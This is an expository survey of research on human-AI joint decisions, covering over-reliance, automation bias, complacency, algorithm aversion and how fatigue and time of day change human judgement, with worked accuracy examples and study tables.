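# Modelling, tracking and adapting to human biases when people and AI systems decide together

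## People and learning systems deciding together

Human–AI decision making is the study of judgements to which a person and a machine-learning system both contribute. For example, a radiologist reads a scan on which software has marked a suspicious spot. A judge looks at a risk score before setting bail. A contractor picks the better of two chatbot answers, and a company trains its next chatbot on many thousands of these choices. Researchers come to the subject from human factors (the study of how people work with machines, long concerned with cockpits and control rooms), the psychology of judgement and machine learning.

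People make errors in all of these jobs, and the errors follow patterns. People accept bad suggestions, reject good ones, tire, improve with practice and shift their standards without noticing. Engineers can try to model, measure and allow for these patterns, but it is much less settled whether doing so helps outside a simulation or a short online experiment.

### The loop

Each decision concerns a case, such as a scan, a loan application or a pair of chatbot answers. The system produces an output about the case, such as a recommendation, a score or an explanation. Here, *advice* means any such output that a person sees before deciding. The person forms a judgement before or after seeing the advice, and a final decision follows.

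Next, the outcome may or may not become known. A biopsy can show whether a scan was read correctly, but a bank that turns down a loan applicant never finds out whether he would have repaid. In the last step, engineers retrain the model on the recorded decisions and outcomes, the person revises their idea of when to trust the software, or both. This learning makes the process a loop, because an error of judgement today can lead to an error in the system's output next month.

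### Three ways to divide the work

In the most common experimental setup, a model gives advice and a person makes the decision. Mahmood, Lu and Yin formalise this in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*. For a case with features *x*, the model recommends *m(x)*, the person's independent judgement is *h(x)*, and the final decision is *d = f(x, m(x), h(x))*, where *f* describes how the person combines the recommendation with their own judgement. Standard training ignores *f* and chooses *m* to maximise the model's own accuracy, which is the wrong objective unless people always follow the model's recommendation.

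Under routing, the system decides some cases itself and hands the rest to a person. Handing a case over is called *deferral*, and the share of cases the system keeps is its *coverage*. Only the system or the person decides each case, not both, so good routing depends on estimating which of them is more likely to be right.

In labelling, the person's judgement goes into a dataset. The *labeller* may never see the consequences of their judgements, and the model trained on the labels will be used on cases the labeller never saw. For chatbots, the labels are often comparisons between two outputs. Developers can train a *reward model* to predict those comparisons, then use its scores to train the chatbot.

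Real systems mix these arrangements. A hospital might route the easy scans to software and give radiologists advice on the hard ones, and a labeller might work with an AI assistant.

### Names for the errors

*Over-reliance* is accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting correct advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026) use these definitions in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They distinguish both from trust, which is an attitude rather than a behaviour. Someone can distrust a system and still have to follow it, so a questionnaire about trust is a poor guide to whether people will accept the next piece of advice.

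*Bias* is error that consistently goes in one direction, as when a labeller gives every long answer half a point too much. *Noise* is error that averages out over many judgements, as when a labeller's marks vary by half a point either side of the correct mark. *Drift* is a change over time in how a person judges the same kind of case. For example, a moderator in March might remove posts he would have left up in January.

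*Complementarity* means that the person and the AI together do better than either does alone. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026) define it the same way in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, and much of the literature calls it synergy. The standard is demanding because a pair can easily beat the unaided person and still do worse than the AI alone.

### A thousand cases

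Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 900 right. A person reviews every answer, accepting 80 of the 100 wrong ones and rejecting 50 of the 900 right ones. Rejecting a yes-or-no answer means giving the opposite one, so the person corrects 20 wrong answers and replaces 50 right ones with wrong ones. Together they are right in 900 + 20 − 50 = 870 cases, 30 fewer than the AI alone.

The alarming figure here is the 80 per cent rate of over-reliance. But the under-reliance rate, a little under 6 per cent, applies to nine times as many cases, and it matters just as much. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *o* the rate of over-reliance and *u* the rate of under-reliance, then

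pair accuracy = *a*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*),

and the pair beats the AI only when (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*) is greater than *a·u*. A person who catches a fifth of the errors in this example breaks even by spoiling no more than 20 of the 900 right answers. Make the AI right in 990 cases and the same person rescues two, so a third spoiled answer puts the pair behind. The better the AI, the less room there is for a person to disagree with it profitably.

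How often the person follows the AI is very weak evidence of whether they follow it in the right cases. In the example, the person follows the advice in 930 cases. Another person could follow it just as often, reject only wrong answers, and get 970 cases right. A third could also follow it in 930 cases but reject only right answers, and get 830 right. Raees and Papangelis object to agreement as a measure of reliance because it hides whether the person was correct when following the AI.

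Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a more general condition. Suppose that whenever the person's own judgement agrees with the AI's, the final decision follows it. The pair is then more accurate than either partner alone exactly when the AI is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrules it, and the person's own judgement is wrong in more than half of the cases where they give way. If the AI is the more accurate partner, the condition on overruling is enough. In the thousand cases, the AI was wrong in only 20 of the 70 where the person overruled it, well short of half.

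The same authors compared their conditions with data from seven clinical studies. Clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer, and then gave a final diagnosis. The last column below shows the number of cases in which clinicians disagreed with the AI and kept their original diagnosis.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Pair | Stood firm: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
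| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |
| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |

Clinicians and AI together outperformed either alone in three of the seven studies. In all three, the clinicians alone did better than the AI, if only slightly. These data don't establish the "dominance trap" described by Campagner and colleagues, in which a strong AI gradually makes people less willing to correct it, though such an effect may exist. None of the studies varied the AI's accuracy while keeping the clinicians the same, and the pattern could arise simply because a more accurate AI leaves fewer errors to catch. Five of the seven studies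 used a simulated AI, and the striking gain on spinal X-rays comes from seven orthopaedists and twelve images.

### How often pairs beat the better partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) is the standard reference for a wider count. For this preregistered meta-analysis, the researchers searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only papers that gave the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. They measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, corrected for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

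On average, human-AI pairs did clearly better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever partner was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In the decision tasks scored by accuracy, the pair beat the better partner in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44 per cent. Complementarity, in which the pair outperforms both partners, is therefore not rare in these experiments, but an experimenter who compares the pair only with unaided people will not notice when it is missing.

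The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and the same AI accuracy, 73 per cent, for different tasks. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, so they would have done better to copy it. They classified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. The proposed explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. This is still a hypothesis, though it also fits the clinical table.

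Explanations and displays of the AI's confidence are popular remedies, but neither changed the result significantly, whereas the type of task did. Choosing among options or giving a number was associated with losses (*g* = −0.27), while creating open-ended content was associated with a gain (*g* = 0.19) that was not distinguishable from zero. Results also varied greatly, and about 98 per cent of the variation in the comparisons with the better partner came from something other than sampling error, so the average is a weak guide to any particular clinic or court.

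The later synthesis does not support the apparent slow progress in the yearly estimates, which rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those published in 2023. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents search for, read and code experiments on generative AI, gathering 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35). The second estimate is based on only 171 effect sizes, because few experimenters had tested the AI by itself, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked the pipeline themselves, using only 30 papers at each stage. Still, both effects were in the same direction as before, even though almost all the studies were new and tested a different kind of AI.

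Dividing the work between people and AI looks more promising than having the AI give advice, but the evidence is thin. Only three experiments in the 2024 collection split the task in advance. In one of these, Hemmer and colleagues trained a model to classify images and to estimate how well a person would do on each. The model classified the images on which its confidence was higher than its estimate for the person, and passed the rest to the person. Together they reached 84 per cent accuracy, against 67 for people alone and 75 for the AI alone. The 2026 synthesis also found that dividing the work correlated with better results, but the studies it compared differ in many other ways.

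A weakness of this evidence is that most of the studies ended before people could learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the earlier meta-analysis. The typical study was a single session with a median of 30 trials, no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies had conditions in which people learned the correct answer after each case. Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, those conditions averaged *g* = 0.12 and conditions without this feedback averaged −0.17, though neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider where the AI gave explanations, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. It makes sense that explanations help more when people can find out whether they were any good. But none of the experiments deliberately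 varied feedback, and the 0.30 comes from 24 effect sizes, so the finding needs an experimental test before anyone relies on it.

### When the judgements train the system

A wrong label can affect more people than a wrong decision about one loan, because it can shape every answer a model later gives. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, makes this a research priority, and its *Cognitive Science* agenda opens with the problem of "Systematic human error". In AISI's set-up, a model produces text, code or actions, human raters state preferences about them, and developers use those preferences to align the model, or make it behave as people want. AISI assumes that each output has a true quality which is knowable in principle, even if the rater can't see it at once, and that the model has more knowledge of the task than the rater. For instance,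 a rater may have to judge a program without being able to tell from reading it whether it will run.

Collecting more ratings reduces the effect of noise but not of bias. Suppose one answer is correct and another is wrong but confidently written. If raters choose almost at random, with 55 per cent picking the correct answer, the majority of a thousand independent ratings will very probably be right. If 60 per cent prefer the wrong answer because of its confident tone, a thousand ratings only make the mistake look more certain, and the model learns to sound confident. More labels of the same kind would not remove any of the possible sources of systematic error that AISI lists, which include limited attention, faulty reasoning and moral blind spots.

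If the model is assumed to know more than the rater, labelling also resembles the cases where Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than the AI alone. Their experiments concerned tasks that people and AI performed together, so we can only guess how far the result applies to labelling. Letting the AI decide alone is the obvious response to the thousand cases, but it isn't an option when the rater is there to check the AI's own outputs.

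AISI proposes to study whether developers should give more weight to confident raters, pool several raters' answers, let raters talk before they vote, or provide them with weaker AI systems as assistants. A rater with an assistant is deciding with advice, so AISI also wants to know whether these raters rely on the assistant too little or too much, given how accurate it is.

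## Why people follow wrong advice and ignore right advice

A rater with an AI assistant can trust it too much or too little. Psychologists have found many people making each mistake, but for a long time the evidence for each came from a different field. Human-factors researchers put students and pilots in simulated cockpits and saw them follow faulty computers. Forecasting researchers saw people turn down help from formulas that had forecast more accurately than they had. The experiments asked people to do rather different things, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to.

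### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

*Automation bias* is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own. It can lead to two kinds of mistake. In a *commission error*, which is a form of over-reliance, a person acts on a wrong prompt without checking it or despite evidence against it. In an *omission error*, the system fails to report a problem and the person misses it too, because they take the lack of a warning to mean that all is well.

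*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested for both in a simulated flight task. Eighty students each flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention, while also watching four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a waypoint, they had to press the correct button. Half the students had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

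Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on this and later experiments, gives the full scores. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The table shows the average number of events handled correctly, with the middle row calculated by subtraction.

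| Events | Without the aid | With the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid correct (88 events) | 72 | 83 |
| Aid silent or wrong (12 events) | 12 | 6 |
| All 100 events | 84 | 89 |

In the 1999 paper, students with the aid did better over the whole session than students without it, because it helped them with eleven of the ordinary events and hurt them on about six of the events where it failed. If people kept behaving the same way, the aid would have to fail on about one event in five before they were better off without it. The paper's abstract reports that people without the aid outperformed people with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) said the disparity "should set off alarm bells", but people without the aid did better only when it failed.

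The scoring may also exaggerate the number of errors that the aid caused. For the six unannounced events, any button press counted as noticing, even a press of the wrong button. Students without the aid noticed 97 per cent of these events but handled only 82 per cent of the ordinary events correctly.

On average, these students underrated the computer, guessing that it announced 81 per cent of events when the true figure was 94. Students who agreed that the computer let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. However, they answered these questions after the flights, so some may just have been describing what they had done.

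A second experiment in the NASA report, with 144 students, tested several safeguards. Adding a second crew member, ordering people to verify every instruction, and putting the word "Verify" on the screen made no difference to either kind of error. Teaching people about the two errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 of six to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events. This may be because seeing an instruction can prompt people to check it, but they get no cue to look for an event that the aid has missed.

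### How attention connects the errors

*Complacency* is checking an automated system less often than its error rate warrants. Researchers don't always distinguish it from automation bias in the same way. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues) treats wrong advice as the trigger for automation bias and missing advice as a test of complacency, so what Skitka calls an omission error would count as complacency.

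*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provides the best-known evidence for complacency. In the study, 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated system monitored for malfunctions, and they had to spot any it missed. The share of malfunctions the system detected stayed constant, either high or low, for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

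After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at spotting its failures than people with the variable one. But when monitoring was their only task, people spotted failures very efficiently, and the system's reliability made no difference. This suggests that blind faith in the machine isn't the whole explanation, since it should have had an effect here too.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explain complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of how people allocate attention. In their account, when an aid covers one of a person's several tasks, the person gives more attention to the others. The aid is usually right, so nothing bad happens, and the person learns that it is safe to look away. If the aid then fails silently, the person isn't looking and makes an omission error. If it gives a wrong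 instruction, the person may not check the raw evidence, or may look at it without taking it in, and so makes a commission error.

Professionals make these errors too. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air-traffic controllers a device that predicted conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When it failed near the end of the simulation, considerably fewer controllers noticed the conflict than when they worked without the device. Mosier and colleagues (1998) gave pilots a false automated alert that told them to shut down an engine. All of them shut it down, though in interviews they insisted that they would only reduce its power to idle.

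### Turning away from good advice

*Algorithm aversion* is a reluctance to use an algorithm even when it does better than the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named it in *Algorithm Aversion*. They asked people to stake a bonus on forecasts by either a statistical model or a person, such as forecasts of how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. They had seen it make mistakes, and they lost confidence in a model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistakes.

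Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation*. Their participants estimated things like a stranger's weight from a photograph or a song's place in the charts, then saw advice and could revise their answers. They moved further towards the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from other people. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. People who made forecasts for a living gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and this made them less accurate.

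These findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg et al. mostly studied people who had not seen the algorithm make a mistake, while Dietvorst et al. found that aversion set in after people had seen one. The results also depend on what the algorithm is compared with, since someone may prefer an algorithm's judgment to a stranger's and still prefer their own judgment to both.

The cockpit experiments also gave people less time to think than Dietvorst's, whose participants could consider whether they wanted a model's help at all. Skitka's students already had the aid, and they had to decide from second to second whether to check it while steering with the other hand. That may explain why they followed most of its wrong instructions even though they underrated it.

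### Radiologists who do both

Two experiments published in 2023 seem to reach opposite conclusions about radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The clinical history improved their diagnoses, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though they contained useful information. Compared with an ideal reader who combined all the evidence by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions. They also treated each prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

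In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues found that radiologists seemed to follow an AI much too readily. Twenty-seven radiologists assigned mammograms to the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was correct, the least experienced radiologists chose the right category for about 80 per cent of mammograms and the most experienced for 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20 and 46 per cent.

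A radiologist can give an AI too little weight and still follow its wrong advice. Suppose her own reading of a scan puts the odds at 2 to 1 against cancer, while the AI's evidence favours cancer by 9 to 1. If the two are independent, multiplying them by Bayes' rule gives odds of 9 to 2 in favour. A radiologist who gives the AI half the weight it deserves uses the square root of its odds, 3 to 1, and arrives at 3 to 2 in favour. She still follows the AI, so if there is no cancer, she has accepted wrong advice.

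On the next scan, the AI's evidence is the same but her own reading is 4 to 1 against cancer. If she gave the AI's evidence full weight, the odds would be 9 to 4 in favour of cancer. She gives it half weight, which makes them 4 to 3 against, so she keeps her diagnosis. If this patient does have cancer, she has rejected right advice. Her attitude to the AI is the same for both scans, and only the strength of her own opinion has changed. This would also help to explain why experience partly protected Dratsch's radiologists, since an expert has firmer evidence of her own to set against a wrong suggestion.

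The studies' designs explain some of the remaining difference. Agarwal and colleagues used a real AI's predictions and could compare aided readings with unaided ones. Dratsch and colleagues planted the errors and gave a suggestion with every mammogram, so nobody knows how the same radiologists would have read those 12 mammograms without one. The wrong suggestions clearly did harm, but difficult images may explain part of the 60-point drop.

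*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a course on using AI critically. The doctors diagnosed the same six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations if they wished. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 85 per cent for those given unaltered advice. The trial was small and used written cases rather than patients, but it shows that wrong advice from a language model can mislead doctors who have had training and are free to ignore it.

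### When the advice leans one way

The errors of real AI systems usually follow patterns. If most of a model's training examples belong to one category (*class imbalance*), the model tends to choose that category too often. People have a related weakness called *base-rate neglect*: they give too little weight to how common something is. A doctor might diagnose a rare disease because the symptoms fit, forgetting that they fit the common cold just as well.

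von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, put the two together in an online experiment. Forty-six adults in the UK decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. They gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and could then change their own. Each person worked through 60 cases with a model trained on equal numbers of the three diseases, and 60 with a model trained mostly on dengue. The researchers selected the cases so that each model was right exactly half of the time, which meant that the models differed in the pattern of their errors but not in how many they made.

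| | Balanced model | Dengue-heavy model |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to right advice after a wrong first answer | 55% | 12% |
| Kept a right first answer against wrong advice | 58% | 75% |

The dengue-heavy model therefore led to less over-reliance and far more under-reliance. Von Felten and colleagues suggest that people noticed the lopsided errors and stopped following its advice, much as Dietvorst's participants did. This was partly sensible, but it also led them to reject a lot of correct advice.

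The same people still picked up some of the model's bias. Seeing advice made them less likely to choose dengue when the model was balanced, but not when it was dengue-heavy. The odds of choosing dengue rather than a cold after advice, relative to the odds before it, were twice as high with the dengue-heavy model. Over the trials, their diagnoses *before* advice also moved towards dengue with the dengue-heavy model and away from it with the balanced one. So people may absorb an AI's bias even if they reject its advice in individual cases.

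The second finding needs more caution than the first, because the researchers added the analysis of change over time after registering their plan. It is also debatable whether the model amplified a bias that people already had. The researchers inferred that people initially neglected dengue's base rate only a little, because they chose it less often than a cold. But the instructions described dengue as very rare, with only six locally acquired cases in Europe, and people still chose it nearly two-thirds as often as a cold, which looks like a good deal of neglect. However, the cases shown with the balanced model were spread evenly over the three diseases, so a participant who followed the real-world rates would have got many of them wrong.

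An AI that is wrong half the time is also unusually inaccurate. On ordinary test data the two models were right in 82 and 73 per cent of cases, and people might have treated them differently at those levels of accuracy.

### Is rare checking a bias?

Some researchers think that calling people "complacent" condemns them for behaving sensibly. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, in a discussion of accident investigations, quotes Moray and Inagaki (2000), who object that the term blames the operator for failing to detect a signal. Checking one instrument takes attention from others, so a person who constantly checks a very reliable aid will neglect something else. We can judge whether someone was complacent only if we know how much checking would have been right.

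For a single piece of advice, the calculation is short. Let *q* be the chance that the advice is wrong, *s* the chance that a check would reveal this, *L* the loss from acting on wrong advice and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

*q · s · L* > *c*.

If advice is wrong 6 per cent of the time and a check always reveals it, the check is worth making when it costs less than 6 per cent of the loss it might prevent. A careful person will often be right to skip the check, and will then follow all the wrong advice they receive.

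Monitoring over time needs a slightly different calculation. Suppose that an aid misses *λ* faults an hour, that each fault costs *d* for every hour it goes unnoticed, and that each look at the instruments costs *k*. Someone who looks every *T* hours pays *k/T* an hour for looking. A fault waits *T*/2 hours on average before they see it, which adds *λdT*/2 an hour. The total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k* / *λd*).

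If an improved aid misses a hundredth as many faults, the best interval between checks becomes ten times as long. An optimal checker therefore looks less often as the aid improves, though never stops looking, and takes longer to notice each fault. In a task like Skitka's, where a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if nobody responded, someone who looked every 17 seconds would miss about 41 per cent of unannounced gauge events. Her students missed roughly the same share, so poor detection alone isn't enough to show that someone is complacent.

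The experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues doesn't settle the matter either. People who adjusted their checking only to the aid's average reliability should have done about as well with the variable system as with a constant system whose reliability was midway between the high and low ones. People did much better than that with the variable system, but they could still have been checking optimally, because an aid that has just changed may change again and is worth watching. They also monitored well when they had no other work, as optimal checkers would if the only drawback of checking is that it takes them away from other work.

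Skitka's experiment offers better evidence of a real bias, though not proof. Students with the aid did not steer significantly better than students without it, and they found the tasks just as difficult, which suggests they weren't saving their attention for a more important job. Following the wrong instructions is also hard to excuse, because each instruction specified which gauge or part of the map to check, and a glance would have revealed the error. But the students took part for course credit, so there is no natural way to weigh a missed gauge against a wobble in the steering, and therefore no way to say exactly how often they should have looked.

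*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with several tasks. The model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention and finds the one with the lowest penalty. Unlike in the simple formula above, the best pattern of looking did not depend on how reliable the aid was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with an aid whose reliability was high and constant did monitor inefficiently by the model's standard. But they became more efficient over time, whereas complacency should have made them less so. Perhaps they were still learning how to divide their attention.

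A mechanism can produce complacency every time without involving a special fault in how people regard machines. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* describes a computer simulation, built from simple connected units, that reproduces both complacency and its reduction when the automation's reliability varies.

To distinguish bias from sensibly saving effort, an experimenter would have to fix in advance how much effort looking takes, record where people look, and compare this with the best they could have done. Another approach is to remove the effort of looking. Skitka explains the reasoning for written scenarios in which the automated reading and the ordinary gauge are equally prominent, and people know exactly how reliable each is. Someone who follows the automated reading when the gauge is more reliable saves no attention by doing so, so it is fair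 to call the choice biased.

The mammography experiment comes closer to this than the flight simulators do, because the radiologists could examine the image themselves and weren't also steering an aircraft. But a less experienced radiologist might reasonably think that an AI that has been right ten times in a row is more accurate than she is. The researchers would need to know how accurate she is without the AI's suggestions to show that she gave them too much weight.

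Using a person's own losses as the standard raises another difficulty. A rater paid a fixed fee per label loses time by checking and may lose nothing by approving a bad answer, while the developer who trains a model on that answer could lose a great deal. In the notation above, the rater's *L* is much smaller than the developer's, so the rater can check as often as makes sense for them but far less often than the developer needs. Telling raters to be less complacent is unlikely to help much, because the problem is what the job rewards.

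## How judgement changes with fatigue, practice and rare events

A rater's judgement can change even if their pay stays the same. Some changes take minutes and others take weeks, while one depends on the mix of cases rather than on time.

Psychologists separate two things that can change in a person's judgement. *Discrimination* is how well the person can tell one kind of case from another, such as a scan with cancer from a scan without. The *decision threshold* is how much evidence they want before they say yes. A radiologist who loses discrimination may miss more cancers and raise more false alarms, while one whose threshold rises will miss more cancers but raise fewer false alarms. So a change in one kind of error is not enough to show that someone has got better or worse at reading scans.

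### Within a session

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss submarines and aircraft after 30 to 45 minutes on watch. Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force. In experiments published in 1948, he had observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half-hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the *vigilance decrement*. It is the reason for rules that give airport baggage screeners a break every 20 to 30 minutes and cervical screeners a break every 10 to 15 minutes.

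Nearly all the evidence came from laboratories. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) found 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in a medical database, only four of them of people doing their real jobs. Their own study covered 360 specialists who read the mammograms of 1.07 million women in the English screening programme. The specialists set their own pace and took breaks when they liked.

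At the start of a session, readers recalled 4.66 per cent of women for further tests. By the 100th woman since their last break they recalled 3.69 per cent, and by the 200th 3.24 per cent. They also sped up, from 74 seconds per woman to 55. Their cancer detection rate did not change significantly, so Taylor-Phillips and colleagues conclude that readers become more accurate as they go on, and that screening services should let them work as long as they choose.

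The estimate for cancer detection is less reassuring than that conclusion. With every five further women, the odds of detecting a cancer were multiplied by 0.998 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Over 100 women, this compounds to a fall of about 4 per cent, with an interval from an 11 per cent fall to a 2 per cent rise. An earlier study of Norwegian screening found a statistically significant fall of 5 per cent over the first 100 cases, so the two countries may well have the same small decline. Per thousand women, the Norwegian readers raised ten fewer false alarms and found 0.2 fewer cancers, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much weight is given to each.

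A rising threshold for recall would explain most of this. The English readers became less willing to recall women during a session, but their discrimination showed no clear change. Their recall rate fell fastest at the start, which looks more like warming up than tiring. Breaks partly reversed the fall. Readers recalled about 5 per cent of women after at least eight hours away, and 4.7 per cent after a break of 20 minutes or more. A compulsory break might therefore cause some needless recalls as well as giving readers a rest.

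This doesn't contradict Mackworth's results, because his observers had a different task. The clock set their pace, and they could not go back to a jump they had missed. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that a mammogram stays on the screen until the reader moves on. A labeller working through a queue is in the same position as the radiologist, while someone supervising a self-driving car is much closer to Mackworth's observers.

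### Case order and who works when

Average accuracy can rise or fall during a session even if no individual's accuracy changes, because some people stop earlier than others. Suppose one reader recalls 6 per cent of women and always stops after 50, while another recalls 2 per cent and always reads 200. Their average recall rate is 4 per cent for the first 50 women and 2 per cent after that. Taylor-Phillips and her co-authors checked for this effect by comparing only sessions of at least a given length, and the recall rate still fell.

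The order of the cases could produce the same illusion if the more worrying mammograms came first. But in the trial that supplied the data, two readers went through the same batch in opposite orders for half of the women. Both readers' recall rates fell, whereas an effect of case order would have made one rate fall and the other rise.

The most famous claim about tired decision makers comes from Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), who studied parole hearings in Israel. They found that favourable rulings became much rarer during each session, then recovered after a meal break. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that the hearings were not in random order. Prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often anyway, tended to come last before a break. Danziger's team answered that the pattern survived when they controlled for legal representation. Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation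 that, if favourable rulings take longer, judges could produce part of the pattern just by not starting a long case right before a break. The judges may still have been tired, but these hearings are poor evidence of it because their order was not random.

### Over a day and a week

*Effect of time of day on radiology image interpretations* (Alshabibi, Suleiman and colleagues, 2020) analysed 197 readings of mammogram test sets. Specificity, the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly clears, was 82.74 per cent in the early morning and 71.70 per cent in the late morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites these figures as an example of radiologists' performance changing during the day.

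Each of the 197 radiologists apparently read at only one time of day, so the study compares early readers with late readers instead of following the same people through the day. Alshabibi and colleagues adjusted for experience and specialist training, but people who read at ten o'clock may differ in other ways from those who read at eight. Specificity was back at 81 per cent between two and four in the afternoon and down to 74 per cent after four, so fatigue could explain the pattern only if it came and went. The study found no significant effect of time of day on the share of cancers that readers located. The readings took place in workshops, where a third of the cases were malignant, many times the rate in screening.

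Vosshenrich and colleagues (2021) assessed radiology residents, who are doctors in training, by how much their supervisors edited their reports. *Study Shows Fatigue Affects Quality of Radiology Resident Reporting*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes how software compared 117,402 final reports with the residents' drafts using the Jaccard coefficient. This divides the number of words two texts share by the number that appear in either. Final reports from the end of a shift were 16 per cent less similar to their drafts by this measure than those from the beginning. Similarity was lowest on Fridays and rose temporarily after lunch.

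The data describe a department's working week rather than each resident's. The researchers pooled the reports by weekday and shift, and one of the temporary rises came when a rested colleague joined a shift, which raised the average without any tired resident recovering. The score also reflects how much text supervisors change, not how accurate the report is. A supervisor can correct "no fracture" to "fracture" by changing one word, but may change fifty words because they dislike the resident's prose. Supervisors may also edit differently late in the day.

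Serious errors are better evidence, though they are rare. In *Increased error rates in preliminary reports issued by radiology residents*, Ruutiainen and colleagues examined 8,062 reports, of which 79 differed in a major way from the final version. After adjusting for the type of scan and whether the patient was in hospital, the odds of a major discrepancy were 1.94 times as high in the last two hours of consecutive 12-hour night shifts (95 per cent confidence interval 1.18 to 3.21). Everyone reached the end of the shift at the same time of morning, so the cause might be either the length of the shift or the hour.

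Engineers who build simulated experts often assume that people start each day fresh, as Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) do in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Given the Friday scores, a night's sleep may not be enough for residents to recover fully, but we can't tell without following them individually.

### When the target is rare

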